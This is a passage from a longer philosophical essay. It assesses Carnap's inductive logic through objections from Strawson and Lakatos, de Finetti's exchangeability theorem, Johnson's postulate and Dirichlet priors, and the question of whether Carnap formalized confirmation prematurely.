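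Maher also considers a broader version of the objection, raised by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Scientists change their vocabulary as science advances, so the growth of science might overthrow the theory that was supposed to explain how evidence supports science. Maher answers that new types of property do no harm. The theory would be in trouble only if scientists discovered that something like colour was not a genuine type of property, and he cannot think of a case. Scientists have learned a great deal about colour in four centuries, and it is still a type of property. The nearest example he finds is the amount a body contains of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed things released when they burned. Modern chemists hold that this amount is always zero, which makes it useless for most purposes, but it is still a type of property.

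This is a good answer to the charge that Carnap's inductive logic depends on irrelevant words if the charge is about his whole career, but the charge still holds against the 1950 system. Before he wrote any formula, Carnap could have asked whether an unused word should affect the strength of the evidence, and the answer would have excluded c\* as a general measure of support.

### Strawson's objection

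Each of these repairs replaced one exact concept with another, and P. F. Strawson's objection to explication applies to all of them. He argued that an exact substitute, however good, can fail to resolve the original puzzle. He compared offering one to hearing someone sigh that they wish they understood the human heart and handing them a physiology textbook, which may be accurate but is about something else.

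Schroeder and Preston explain that Strawson accepted that scientists may replace a loose concept with an exact one for the purposes of a science. He also thought that a philosopher could usefully compare a formal concept with the ordinary one. He objected to replacing concepts that people use outside science, for purposes that the exact concept does not serve. He thought that one has to describe how people actually use such a concept to remove a puzzle about it.

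Carnap replied that there is no sharp boundary between everyday and scientific concepts, and that people who think they know how to use an ordinary word "often deceive themselves". For example, he said, ordinary ways of talking about motion had led to Zeno's paradoxes, in which a runner seems unable to finish a race. Schroeder and Preston answer that the paradoxes arose when a philosopher misinterpreted words that had caused nobody else any trouble. In their view, a tool is not defective just because it fails in an unusual situation that philosophers have put it in.

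"Confirms" is a hard case for both sides because scientists use the word, but it does not belong to any particular science. Schroeder and Preston call confirmation a methodological concept. Strawson's concession to science therefore does not settle whether Carnap's replacement was a good one. That depends on whether scientists can use the replacement to do what they did with "confirms."

Maher defends explication by describing how an exact statement can help us assess a vague one. Trying to write the exact version often shows that the original was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones well in other cases, the truth of the exact statement is some reason to believe the ordinary one. It may also be possible to translate a proof of the exact statement back into ordinary language and check whether it still looks sound. Schroeder and Preston reply with a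 dilemma. If the exact concept differs much from the ordinary one, a proof about it will not carry over. If it differs little, a person could have argued in ordinary language all along, without presenting the formal work.

Schroeder and Preston test the method on Hempel's paradox of the ravens. Maher accepts that a white shoe can be evidence that all ravens are black. He imagines a world of two objects, each with a probability of 0.001 of being a raven and 0.1 of being black. If the first object is neither a raven nor black, the probability that the second is a non-black raven falls from 0.0009 to 0.0006, so the law that all ravens are black becomes slightly more probable. Schroeder and Preston object that scientists do not treat shoes as evidence about ravens. They argue that the calculation treats the world as one bag from which people draw objects at random, whereas real observation is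 more like drawing from many bags whose contents people roughly know. A wardrobe is one such bag, and people do not expect to find a raven in it. A shoe from the wardrobe could never have been a counterexample, so they think it cannot support the law.

They conclude that Maher has changed the subject, but a follower of Carnap could reasonably reply that what people know about wardrobes is evidence too, and Carnap always required people to use all their relevant evidence. Once that evidence includes the fact that the object came from a place without birds, the formula need not count the shoe as support for the hypothesis. On this reading, the calculation revealed an assumption about how the object was chosen that the informal version of the paradox had left unstated.

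The die example gives the Carnapian answer its best support, because it escapes the dilemma. Suppose someone asks whether the report of an even number confirms "not a six". The question has two meanings, so no exact concept could prove that the answer is yes or no. But once firmness and increase in firmness have numbers, anyone can see that the questioner has to say which one they mean. Maher puts this kind of help first on his list, and it does not require the exact concept to match the ordinary one.

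Carnap's function was a sound explicatum for use in decisions. Someone deciding whether to bet on "not a six" needs to know that its probability is now 2/3, and it doesn't matter that the probability used to be higher. But a scientist who asks whether an experiment has supported a theory usually wants to know what difference the experiment made, and the function that Carnap published in 1950 as the degree of confirmation does not measure that. Sznajder reports that Carnap came to describe probability1 as the value a rational person should use to calculate the expected benefit of an action, probably under Kemeny's influence, and that he eventually stopped presenting it as a theory of confirmation.

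## The view that the project succeeded in a changed form

Some philosophers think that critics attacked claims Carnap never made, and that his inductive logic does well at what he meant it to do. Other defenders care less about what he meant and point out that one can also derive his formulas from a person's own judgments about a situation, and that statisticians rely on them.

### A function stipulated for a purpose

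The philosopher Alan Hájek objected that any particular choice of λ is arbitrary, and that Carnap's symmetry requirements are "hardly logical truths". Maher answers that an explicatum is something people stipulate for a purpose. To explicate inductive probability, they first choose a limited range of propositions, then define a function on them by listing axioms. Symmetry is one of the axioms, so it is true by definition. The choice of λ isn't arbitrary either, because people choose it to make the function agree well enough with their ordinary judgments. The function is also logical in Carnap's sense, since its definition fixes every value without relying on facts about the world. For example, the definition may set a probability at 1/5, but not at the proportion of people with blue eyes.

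In Maher's method, whoever defines the function also states the background evidence it is based on, and can define a different function for different background evidence. Maher can therefore answer Glennan's example of the urn and the coin, but his method differs considerably from the single all-purpose method that Carnap recommended in 1952. It also relies heavily on the person defining the function, who must already know roughly how fast to learn from an urn.

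A function that gives extra weight to every state description in which bird a is blue would also meet Maher's condition that its values follow from its definition. Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Carnap's inductive logic, therefore think that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for a probability to be logical. In their view, the function must also treat all individuals alike, as c\* does. But someone who speaks a language with "grue" could define a function that meets both conditions. Maher's answer works against the charge that Carnap's axioms are false, but people still need a reason to use one stipulated function rather than another.

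### How much Carnap claimed

Leitgeb and Carus stress that Carnap never called c\* the only adequate function. In the preface to his 1950 book, he wrote that he would develop it "chiefly for the purpose of presenting a concrete example". He also noted in the same preface that for any two inductive methods, each does better than the other in some possible world. Sznajder thinks that many early critics wrongly took Carnap to have endorsed a single rational function. Their reading had some basis, since he had said he planned to select one in the end.

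Commentators often describe Carnap as drifting from a logical conception of probability to a subjective one, although he insisted that his basic view had never changed. In a 2018 talk, *What Is Probability, Or: Rudolf Carnap, Logical Bayesian?*, Sznajder asks whether these labels are the problem, and reconstructs inductive logic as a project in explication. On this reading, Carnap was building a versatile framework for laying out conceptual possibilities rather than trying to discover objective logical relations. For example, two scientists who disagree about how quickly to learn from data can use the continuum to express this as a difference in λ. The reading fits his work from 1952 onwards well, because each new parameter let people state another possible view, but it fits his 1945 work less well, because there he offered a single function and argued for it by its consequences.

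### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti approached induction through an individual's beliefs. In the 1930s he asked what follows if that person's probabilities are exchangeable (symmetrical, in Carnap's terms), meaning that the order of the observations does not affect their probability.

Suppose that somebody has exchangeable probabilities for an endless sequence of birds. De Finetti proved that this person's probabilities are exactly those of someone who thinks that each bird has the same unknown chance p of being blue, independently of the others, and who has some opinion about what p is. If μ stands for that opinion, the probability of a particular sequence of n birds, h of them blue, is

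$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}\,d\mu(p)$$

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if the chance of blue is p. The integral averages this probability over all values of p, giving more weight to those the person finds more likely. Any average of this kind gives exchangeable probabilities, and each exchangeable set of probabilities corresponds to only one μ.

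Three opinions about p reproduce functions that Carnap considered for the world of four birds:

| Opinion about p | Probability that all four are blue | Probability of blue, blue, not blue, not blue | Carnap's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value is equally likely | 1/5 | 1/30 | c\* |
| It is certainly 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/16 | equal weight for every state description |
| It is either 0 or 1, with equal probability | 1/2 | 0 | the limit as λ approaches 0 |

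The theorem connects the two concepts that Carnap separated in 1945. A person with exchangeable beliefs reasons as if estimating an unknown long-run frequency, so each observed bird is evidence about that frequency and therefore about the next bird. A person who is certain of the frequency learns nothing from the birds, which is why the function that gives every state description equal weight was useless.

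The person need not believe that anything in nature selected p at random. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of white balls and balls of another colour. The mixture is fixed, and nobody drew it from a collection of possible mixtures. Exchangeability describes how the person uses information about the draws, not the process that produces them.

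De Finetti's representation theorem holds for infinite sequences but can fail for finite ones. Suppose someone draws both balls from a bag containing one blue and one red. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. If the theorem applied, the probability of drawing two blue balls would be the average of p², where p is the unknown chance of blue on each draw. Two blue balls are impossible, so that average would have to be zero. This requires p to be 0 with certainty, but then the first ball could not have been blue.

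### Johnson's postulate and the Dirichlet prior

De Finetti's theorem allows any opinion about p. W. E. Johnson had found an assumption that narrows the choice to Carnap's formula, in work published posthumously in 1932. The assumption, which Carnap later built into his continuum, is that the probability that the next observation is of a given kind depends only on the count of that kind and the sample size. The statistician I. J. Good named it the "sufficientness" postulate. According to Huttegger, Johnson's argument had gaps, which Sandy Zabell closed in 1982.

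The core of the argument needs only arithmetic. Suppose that birds are blue, red or green, and compare these samples of ten:

| Sample | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The probability that the next bird is green must be the same in A as in B, because the green count and the sample size are the same. The three probabilities add up to 1, so between A and B red's probability must fall by as much as blue's rises. Blue also goes from four birds to five between C and D, so its probability rises by the same amount, and red's must again fall by that amount. Going from three red birds to two therefore lowers red's probability by as much as going from six to five. Repeating this for other counts shows that, in a sample of a given size, each additional bird of a colour raises that colour's probability by the same amount.

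Exchangeability then ties samples of different sizes together, because "blue, then red" must be as probable as "red, then blue" after any sample. If every finite sequence has a positive probability and people learn something from the observations, the only possible rule for an endless sequence is

$$P(\text{next is of kind } i)=\frac{n_i+\alpha_i}{n+\alpha}$$

where n is the sample size, $n_i$ is the number of observations of kind i, the $\alpha_i$ are positive constants and α is their sum. This is the formula of Carnap's Basic System, with $\alpha_i$ in place of λγ<sub>i</sub>. The argument requires at least three kinds. With only "blue" and "not blue", the blue count and the sample size already determine the other count, so Johnson's postulate rules nothing out.

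For endless sequences, Johnson's assumptions also determine the person's opinion about the long-run proportions $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ of the k kinds. It must be a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\,p_2^{\alpha_2-1}\cdots p_k^{\alpha_k-1}$$

After an observation of kind i, the person's new opinion is another Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha_i$ increased by 1. Someone who starts with a constant of 1 for each colour and sees sample B ends with 6 for blue, 3 for red and 4 for green, and so gives blue a probability of 6/13 for the next bird. Statisticians value this property because it lets them update an opinion by adding counts.

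Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, calls Carnap's derivation of the rule "one of the most appealing theorems in the Bayesian field" and thinks too few people know it. He derives the same rule from conditions on choices. For example, suppose a doctor knows which diseases earlier patients had and must choose a treatment for the next patient. One of Wakker's conditions is that each further case of a disease makes a bet on that disease more attractive. A doctor whose choices meet all the conditions chooses as if using Carnap's rule. This connects the rule to observation more clearly than Carnap did, because people can observe a doctor's choices but not a logical probability.

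In 1973 the statistician Thomas Ferguson extended the Dirichlet distribution to cases with infinitely many possible outcomes. *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang, 2026) describes the resulting Dirichlet process as the cornerstone of Bayesian nonparametrics, the branch of statistics that does not assume a distribution with a fixed number of parameters. The process's predictions are a weighted average of a prior guess and the observed frequencies, which correspond to the logical and empirical factors that Carnap averaged in 1952.

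Lijoi and colleagues also state a theorem that improves on Carnap's reasoning. Suppose that a person's beliefs are exchangeable and that every prediction is a weighted average of a fixed prior guess and the observed frequencies. Unless one of the two always gets all the weight, the prior guess must get α/(α + n) and the frequencies n/(α + n). Carnap had chosen weights of this form for simplicity, but exchangeability already required them.

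### Exchangeability as a judgment

Early on, Carnap treated symmetry as a requirement of reason for anyone without evidence that distinguishes the individuals. For de Finetti, exchangeability was a personal judgment about a particular situation, based on some knowledge of it. As Huttegger explains, de Finetti's view makes Carnap's formula rational only relative to its assumptions. Someone who accepts the assumptions but rejects the predictions is inconsistent, but nobody has to accept the assumptions.

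A person can then replace exchangeability where it doesn't fit. c\* missed the pattern in the alternating birds because it ignores order. Someone who suspects that each bird's colour depends on the one before can instead judge that only the number of each kind of transition matters, a condition called Markov exchangeability. If twelve alternating birds end with one that is not blue, all five earlier non-blue birds were followed by a blue one. Applying Carnap's rule to those transitions alone, with λ = 2, gives a probability of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 6/7 that the next bird is blue, whereas c\* gives 1/2.

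De Finetti also studied partial exchangeability, which suits a medical trial with men and women. A researcher may judge that the order of results makes no difference within each group, but be unwilling to treat a man's result as interchangeable with a woman's.

Carnap moved some way towards this view. In 1971 he distinguished a credence function, which describes what a person believes at a given time, from a credibility function, which describes how that person would respond to any evidence, starting from none. He required symmetry only of credibility functions and agreed that a credence function without it may still be rational. Leitgeb and Carus find it hard to tell whether this leaves a substantial disagreement with de Finetti or only a difference in emphasis. But Carnap still thought that reason requires symmetry of people who know nothing about a situation, and de Finetti disagreed.

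The older idea still has supporters. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) develops a new inductive logic and proves that, in standard probability models, exchangeability is a special case of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to distinguish between them. In practice, people often rely on exchangeability while doubting that it is strictly true. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) cites Leibniz's complaint to Bernoulli that causes do not remain constant. It acknowledges that the usual assumptions are very limited but still calls the algorithms based on them impressive.

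### Later inductive logic

The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská continued Carnap's work as a branch of mathematics, which they call pure inductive logic. They treat predicates as symbols without meanings and ask which probability functions satisfy various principles of rationality. The principle of predicate exchangeability, for example, requires that swapping two predicates throughout a sentence not change its probability. *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic* (2013) studies this principle together with language invariance, which requires that a function extend to richer languages without changing its existing values. Language invariance makes precise the demand that an unused word for "heavy" should not affect a prediction about blue birds.

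Other papers, such as *Representation Theorems for Strong Predicate Exchangeability in Pure Inductive Logic* (2015), describe all the functions that satisfy a given principle, much as de Finetti did for exchangeability. Paris and his collaborators also extended many of Carnap's results to languages with relations. But the predicates have no meanings, so "green" and "grue" are interchangeable letters, and someone else must decide which properties they stand for.

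Huttegger worked on analogy, which Carnap had left unfinished. In the medical trial, results for women may be relevant to men, but less so than results for other men. Huttegger weakens partial exchangeability and lets each prediction depend on the counts of that outcome in both groups. With some further conditions, he proves that the probability of outcome i for the next man is

$$\frac{n_{i1}+\beta n_{i2}+\alpha_{i1}}{N_1+\beta N_2+\sum_j\alpha_{j1}}$$

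where $n_{i1}$ and $n_{i2}$ are the numbers of men and women with that outcome, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of men and women observed so far, and β is the weight of a woman's result. Suppose that patients can recover, stay the same or get worse, that each α is 1, and that 6 of 10 men and 16 of 20 women have recovered. If β is 1/2, the next man's probability of recovery is (6 + 8 + 1)/(10 + 10 + 3) = 15/23, or about 0.65. If β is 0, it is 7/13, or about 0.54.

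The weight β stays the same however much data the researchers collect. If half of all men and 80% of all women recover, and the trial enrols equal numbers of each, the prediction for men approaches 60% rather than 50%. Huttegger thinks this lasting influence is appropriate when the results in the two groups depend on each other. If a researcher wrongly assumes that they do, more data will not correct the error. But because the formula is derived from axioms, the researcher can see in advance which assumption to question.

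Work on analogy has continued. In *Analogical reasoning*, Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2025) develop the attribute spaces of Carnap's last system using later work on the geometry of concepts, and test their proposal on existing data. In *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) study a model in which evidence about one system supports a hypothesis about a similar one. They find that in some cases, believing the systems to be more similar lowers the support. This never happens in a second model that they built, and they conclude that the two models capture different types of analogical inference. Formal work thus showed that "analogical inference" covers more than one thing, as it had shown that "confirmation" covers both firmness and increase in firmness.

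Statisticians have also changed Johnson's postulate where it fits badly. Suppose someone has read 1,000 words of a text and wants the probability that the next word will be one that has not yet appeared. Under the Dirichlet process with α = 1, the probability is 1/1,001 whether the reader has met five different words or five hundred. Under the Pitman–Yor process, a popular generalization, it also depends on the number of different words. With typical settings (θ = 1 and σ = 1/2), it is about 0.0035 after five different words and 0.25 after five hundred. *Extended feature allocation models* (2025) adapts the postulate to cases where one individual can have several features.

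The postulate also appears in machine learning. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (2026) corrects a published lower bound on the errors a learner makes by not memorizing rare examples. The original proof strategy works if the expected frequency of an example depends only on its count and the sample size, as it does under a symmetric Dirichlet prior, but that condition doesn't hold in general.

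### What Maher concedes

Maher grants that the functions Carnap defined cover very simple domains and do not apply to most situations of real interest. Carnap never worked out functions for relations such as "heavier than", for continuous quantities such as weight, or for people with rich background evidence, all of which are common in science and everyday life. Maher still calls Carnap's last system a "creditable simple example" of explication, and adds that even an artificially simple example can help to resolve philosophical puzzles.

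Others have since filled some of the gaps, but handling continuous quantities took more than lengthening the list of kinds. Fortini and Petrone prove that a general form of Johnson's postulate leads to the Dirichlet process, then remark that the postulate is reasonable only for data that fall into categories. Observing a bird that weighs 30.1 grams should make a weight of 30.2 grams more likely for the next one, but the postulate forbids this. The Dirichlet process also produces only distributions concentrated on separate points. Statisticians who want a smooth curve therefore combine many simple curves, using the Dirichlet process to determine the mixture.

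On the missing cases, Maher replies that Bayesian statisticians have built probability models for many realistic situations, and he would interpret these models as explications of inductive probability. This shows that the method isn't confined to coloured balls. But it is generous to count these models as successes for Carnap's project, because a statistician can build one without accepting anything distinctive in Carnap's view. A model of a drug's effects, for example, depends on what doctors know about the drug, and someone has to use judgment to build that knowledge into the model.

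### Whether this is Carnap's success

The formula's usefulness is weak evidence for Carnap's interpretation of it. Johnson reached it first, and de Finetti's approach leads to it without any logical probabilities. A statistician who chooses a Dirichlet prior can treat its constants as assumptions about one problem and change them for the next. People now have a set of conditional results rather than the purely logical measure of support that Carnap wanted in 1950. They can use these results to work out what to predict if they judge that the order of observations doesn't matter and that only certain counts do.

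The formula is still a considerable achievement by Carnap's own criteria for an explicatum, because it is exact and simple and people have used it to prove a great many theorems. Carnap later described probability1 as the value to use in rational decisions, and Wakker's derivation from a doctor's choices is close to what he wanted by then. He therefore deserves some credit for the success, though for his later view rather than his 1950 plan.

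His interpretation may also solve the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980 and which the subjective interpretation handles badly. A scientist who has already seen three blue birds is certain of that evidence, so in terms of their present beliefs it cannot make anything more probable. Yet the birds plainly support the prediction that the fourth will be blue. Leitgeb and Carus report a proposed solution that uses Carnap's initial functions, which do not change when a scientist learns something. Under c\*, three blue birds had a probability of 1/4 before anyone looked, and they raise the probability that the fourth is blue from 1/2 to 4/5, whatever the scientist now knows. But a scientist who starts from a different initial function will get different numbers, and Carnap never found a way to make everyone start from the same one.

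## Why the project was abandoned and whether timing was to blame

Statisticians still use Carnap's formula, but few philosophers continued his plan to measure evidential support by logic. Groves reports that after Carnap died in 1970, his collaborators Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, John Kemeny and the logician Haim Gaifman wrote mostly about other subjects. Two others, Richard Jeffrey and the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, kept writing about probability, but from a different point of view. Hintikka and other Finnish philosophers had their own tradition of inductive logic, which predated Carnap's and developed largely apart from it. In the mid-1980s, Jeff Paris's group in Manchester took up the mathematics again.

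Jeffrey studied with Carnap in Chicago and Hempel at Princeton, and he wrote in his *Curriculum Vitae* that his own view, radical probabilism, grew out of this training. According to Arden's *Guide to the Richard C. Jeffrey Papers, 1934-2002*, radical probabilists deny objective probability and give up trying to divide a judgment into a rational part and an empirical part. Carnap's system depended on that division, with the initial weights as the rational part and the observations as the empirical part.

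Jeffrey's view is a form of subjective Bayesianism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A person's beliefs have to obey the laws of probability and respond consistently to evidence, but they don't have to start from any particular weights, or even from symmetric ones. Leitgeb and Carus, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that Carnap moved closer to this position each time he accepted a wider class of functions, and that Jeffrey went further and accepted them all.

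Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had worked out subjective theories of probability by about 1930, but according to Sznajder, logical empiricists hardly discussed them until the American statistician Leonard Savage popularized the approach in the 1950s. Carnap's readers gained this alternative while objections to his system were accumulating. The subjective approach kept the mathematics of probability but did not require anyone to find the right initial probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes Bayesian confirmation theory, now the most popular account of confirmation, as largely the result of replacing Carnap's logical interpretation of probability with a subjective one.

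Most statisticians never joined the project. Carnap had directed his 1952 criticism of unbiased estimates at them, and in his 1963 autobiography he wrote that he had expected counter-arguments, "but so far I have seen none". He thought that people trained in mathematical statistics found it very hard to get used to logical probability. Statisticians developed their Dirichlet models separately. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has argued that one strand of modern statistics is close to Carnap's work in spirit, but Groves points out that this does not show direct influence.

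Later surveys have mostly been discouraging. In 1994 Glennan reported a consensus that Carnap's approach could not succeed, and worried that another criticism might seem pointless. In an encyclopedia article quoted in Silvestre's *Logic of induction* (2007), Branden Fitelson wrote that philosophers now considered the project "not very promising", even by Carnap's own standards. Groves found much the same opinion in 2015, although by then philosophers had begun to reconsider most of Carnap's other work. Leitgeb and Carus are more sympathetic, because they think that every reasonable method of induction fails when its presuppositions are false, and they value Carnap's frameworks for stating some of those presuppositions exactly.

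### Lakatos's charge and Groves's reply

In July 1965 Carnap attended a conference in London, held by Imre Lakatos, Karl Popper and others, that included a section on inductive logic. Lakatos then wrote a long essay for the proceedings. Carnap read a draft, sent criticisms and asked him not to publish it in that volume. The essay appeared there in 1968 without a reply. The draft had not contained the main charge against Carnap, so nobody knows what he thought of that charge.

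Lakatos's *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (reprinted 1978) begins with a warning about successful research. Researchers in a busy programme always have puzzles to solve, and they may stop asking how much of the original problem they have solved. Lakatos called the result a progressive problemshift if they end up with a more interesting problem than the one they started with, and a degenerating problemshift if they end up with a less interesting one. In extreme cases, they work only on problems they created themselves.

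Lakatos needed a standard of this kind because most philosophers thought that Carnap had won his argument with Popper. Popper's refutations had failed and Carnap's theorems were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains how Lakatos reached the opposite conclusion without disputing these facts. Carnap had started with the exciting problem of how facts can partly confirm scientific theories, and he ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Solving each sub-problem made the work look productive while taking it further from its original goal.

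According to Lakatos, Carnap first wanted axioms that people could see to be true, and a measure of support that could judge whether beliefs were rational. When this proved impossible, he settled for a "calculus of coherent beliefs", a retreat that Lakatos described as the complete "abdication of the inductive judge". The calculus helps people make their beliefs fit together but cannot tell them whether those beliefs are reasonable.

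Groves replies that Carnap wanted from the beginning to make people's existing inductive assumptions exact, not to judge whether they were correct. Carnap thought that a system of axioms could be more or less useful but not true or false. Groves blames the misunderstanding partly on Carnap, who in 1950 called probability1 "objective" and "analytic" and said that he and Keynes had the same concept in mind. Keynes, however, thought that people could perceive true relations of probability between propositions.

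The texts support Groves on the question of truth. In the 1950 book, Carnap warned readers that he did not mean that logical relations exist in a "Platonic heaven", and he distanced himself from Keynes's view that intuition can identify them. In an essay from the same year, he wrote that the choice of a language is a practical one that cannot be judged true or false.

But most of Lakatos's charge does not depend on true axioms. It requires only that Carnap gave up a larger aim, and in 1950 Carnap had planned to end with a single confirmation function. In 1952 he still wrote that "One inductive method is here envisaged as covering all inductive problems". By the late 1960s he agreed with Shimony that people always apply inductive logic to a particular investigation, and that different investigations may need different functions. Groves treats this change as secondary, but Lakatos could reasonably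 have treated it as central. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend complained that Lakatos's method in general relies on individual judgment to separate a programme's central commitments from its minor ones.

The claim that Carnap only wanted to make existing assumptions exact also understates his aim. Sznajder calls inductive logic a normative project, meant to provide standards of rationality for beliefs. In 1950 Carnap himself described it as a "critically corrected" reconstruction of how people reason, and correcting a way of reasoning involves judging it to some extent.

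Groves goes further and argues that the programme was progressive by Lakatos's criteria. Lakatos wanted a scientific programme to produce successful new predictions. Groves adapts this to inductive logic by asking for formulas that prove useful in science and everyday life, but admits that there are few examples of scientists using Carnap's formulas. He expects more in future, for instance in choosing between statistical models. That may happen, but by this measure the programme had achieved little when Carnap's colleagues left it.

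Lakatos was therefore wrong about Carnap's original aim, but right that it shrank. What happened to de Finetti's work is relevant to the separate question of whether the smaller problem was also less interesting.

### Could informal analysis have caught the fault?

A project can be too ambitious without formalizing its central concept too early. Carnap did not begin hastily. Sznajder reports that in 1936–37 he still doubted that anyone could define confirmation numerically. By early 1941 he was rereading Keynes and Jeffreys, and he published c\* in 1945. Whether he formalized confirmation too early depends on which of the project's faults further informal work would have prevented.

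More informal analysis before formalizing would very probably have exposed the ambiguity in "confirmation", which can mean either making a hypothesis more probable or making it highly probable. Popper's example of the die requires no formal language, and people already make the distinction when they say that a test result has made an illness more likely, though still unlikely. Yet Carnap treated the two meanings as one in the opening lines of his 1945 paper, where he wrote that probability1 "is the same as the concept of degree of confirmation".

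It is less clear whether timing was to blame for the problem of laws. Before writing any formula, Carnap could have asked whether evidence should be able to make a universal law probable. If he had answered yes, he would have had a reason to reject c\* for infinite worlds. But he would have had to do the calculation to learn that c\* gives such laws no support in those worlds.

Philosophers had had plenty of time to discover grue through informal analysis. Laplace's rule of succession was well over a century old when Goodman published his puzzle in 1946. In his 1947 reply, which Groves quotes, Carnap suggested that Laplace and Reichenbach had "tacitly presupposed" that their rules applied only to purely qualitative properties. If so, careful writers had relied on this restriction for generations without stating it. Goodman defined his predicate using only ordinary words, so somebody could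 have thought of it earlier, but he published it only when there were exact theories to test it against.

Putnam's argument required an exact concept of computability, which mathematicians worked out only in the 1930s, so the argument could not have come from informal analysis.

### Were there independent cases to check the numbers against?

Some cases could show that a formula was badly wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that a report of an even number counts against "not a six", that the next emerald will probably be green, and that alternating birds will probably go on alternating. People can make these judgments without Carnap's theory, so they are fair tests of it. The problem of laws was a weaker test, because Carnap could reply that when scientists call a law well confirmed, they mean only that it will probably hold in the next few instances.

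No case could show whether a particular number was right. After three blue birds, the probability that the next is blue is 4/5 if λ is 2 and about 0.62 if λ is 10. Seeing the fourth bird would not settle which estimate was better. Watching a thousand birds would not help much either, because the two methods differ most when there is the least evidence to check them against, and they come to agree as evidence accumulates. If 600 of the thousand are blue, both give about 0.60 for the next one.

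Carnap did not think his inductive logic needed an empirical check. According to French, Carnap tried to explain to Reichenbach and Savage that an inductive logic can be adequate whether or not it has succeeded empirically. This makes confirmation very different from warmth, Carnap's model for a concept that develops into a number. Someone making a thermometer could at least test whether melting ice gave the same reading each time.

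In 1945, nobody could tell whether an exact degree of confirmation was correct. This problem comes closest to the definition of premature formalization, but nobody can tell now either, so timing does not seem to be to blame.

### Did the repairs bring in what the formula was meant to supply?

If people have to supply the answer by hand each time a formula fails, the formula determines fewer of the answers than its author hoped. The ambiguity in "confirmation" did not force anyone to do this, because Kemeny and Oppenheim could calculate increase in support from the same kind of probabilities Carnap was already using. Their users only had to say which sense of "confirmation" they meant.

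Carnap eventually proposed restricting the axioms about learning from instances to exclude predicates like Goodman's "grue". But anyone who applies this restriction must already know which predicates to exclude.

Carnap answered Putnam by appealing to what physicists would take seriously and to the hypotheses scientists happen to propose. Both appeals are sensible, but they rely on scientists who already know a good deal about which patterns to expect.

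Hintikka's repair to the problem of laws also leaves an important choice to the user. In the simple version with equal weights of 1/3, three positive cases give the law a probability of 4/5. Suppose instead that somebody gives "everything is B" and "nothing is B" initial weights of 0.01 each, and the remaining 0.98 to the claim that both kinds exist. After the same three cases, the probability of the law is

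$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.98\times\frac{1}{4}}\approx 0.04$$

Evidence can now support a law, but how strongly it does so depends mainly on a number that somebody chose before seeing any.

Carnap eventually let experience influence even the choice of symmetry. In a 1971 passage that Groves quotes, he compared throws of a die with daily weather observations. Experience shows that an ace is no more common after another ace than at any other time, so it is reasonable to ignore the order of the throws. Rain is much more common on the day after rain, so a forecaster should not ignore the order of the days. This is good advice, but following it requires learning from past throws and weather before choosing the rule that is supposed to govern learning.

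### Would waiting have changed the outcome?

A delay would have helped with the ambiguity only if Carnap had used the time to look for it. He might then have presented c\* as a measure of how probable a hypothesis is and used another formula for the effect of evidence. Hardly any of his theorems would have changed.

The simple version of Hintikka's system requires only arithmetic, so Carnap could have written it down in 1945. But more time would have helped only if it had led him to require that evidence can make a law probable, and in 1950 he still thought this was unnecessary.

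Waiting would probably have done very little to resolve the grue problem. If Carnap had waited for philosophers to agree on what makes a predicate projectible, he would never have started, and Goodman would have had one less exact theory to examine. Goodman was criticizing formal theories of confirmation by name, so formal work helped to expose the problem, and anyone who argues that Carnap formalized too early has to take that into account.

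Carnap's main book came out in 1950, four years after Goodman's article, and in it he still planned to narrow the confirmation functions down to one. By then he had good evidence that the choice of predicates could reverse a prediction. Even if he was right to publish a definition in 1945, he may have been wrong to leave his larger plan unchanged in the book.

Putnam's result would have been just as true of a system written decades later. Leitgeb and Carus note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the result became the basis of formal learning theory, which studies what different methods can and cannot learn. Researchers could develop that subject because Putnam had an exact claim to disprove.

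### De Finetti's smaller claim

De Finetti is the best comparison because he started even earlier. By 1931 he had published on exchangeability, from which Carnap's formula follows given the right additional assumptions. If formalizing early had been the main mistake, his version should have fared at least as badly.

The difference was in what the two men claimed. Take someone who has seen three blue birds and gives a probability of 4/5 that the fourth is blue:

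| | Carnap in 1950, using c\* | De Finetti |
|---|---|---|
| What 4/5 measures | how strongly the evidence supports the prediction | how strongly this person believes it |
| Why the order of the birds is irrelevant | logic should treat all individuals alike | this person judges that it is |
| Where the initial weights come from | the definition of c\* | this person's opinions |
| Someone else says 0.62 | they are using a different measure of support, which may be a worse one | they started with different opinions |

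Most objections to Carnap apply to the claims in the middle column, which de Finetti did not make. He never said that logic rules out expecting a grue emerald, though that opinion is unusual and may prove wrong. He could allow for laws without changing his theory, because a person can give some initial probability to the claim that every bird is blue, as Hintikka's system does. Putnam's proof applies to anyone who uses de Finetti's theory and whose opinions are computable, but de Finetti did not promise that such a person would learn every pattern.

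This comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Logical empiricists ignored de Finetti's work for about two decades, and it might have had less influence without Savage. His theory also lasted partly because it leaves Carnap's original question unanswered. If two scientists disagree about how strongly the data support a hypothesis because they started with different opinions, de Finetti's theory does not determine which of them is right.

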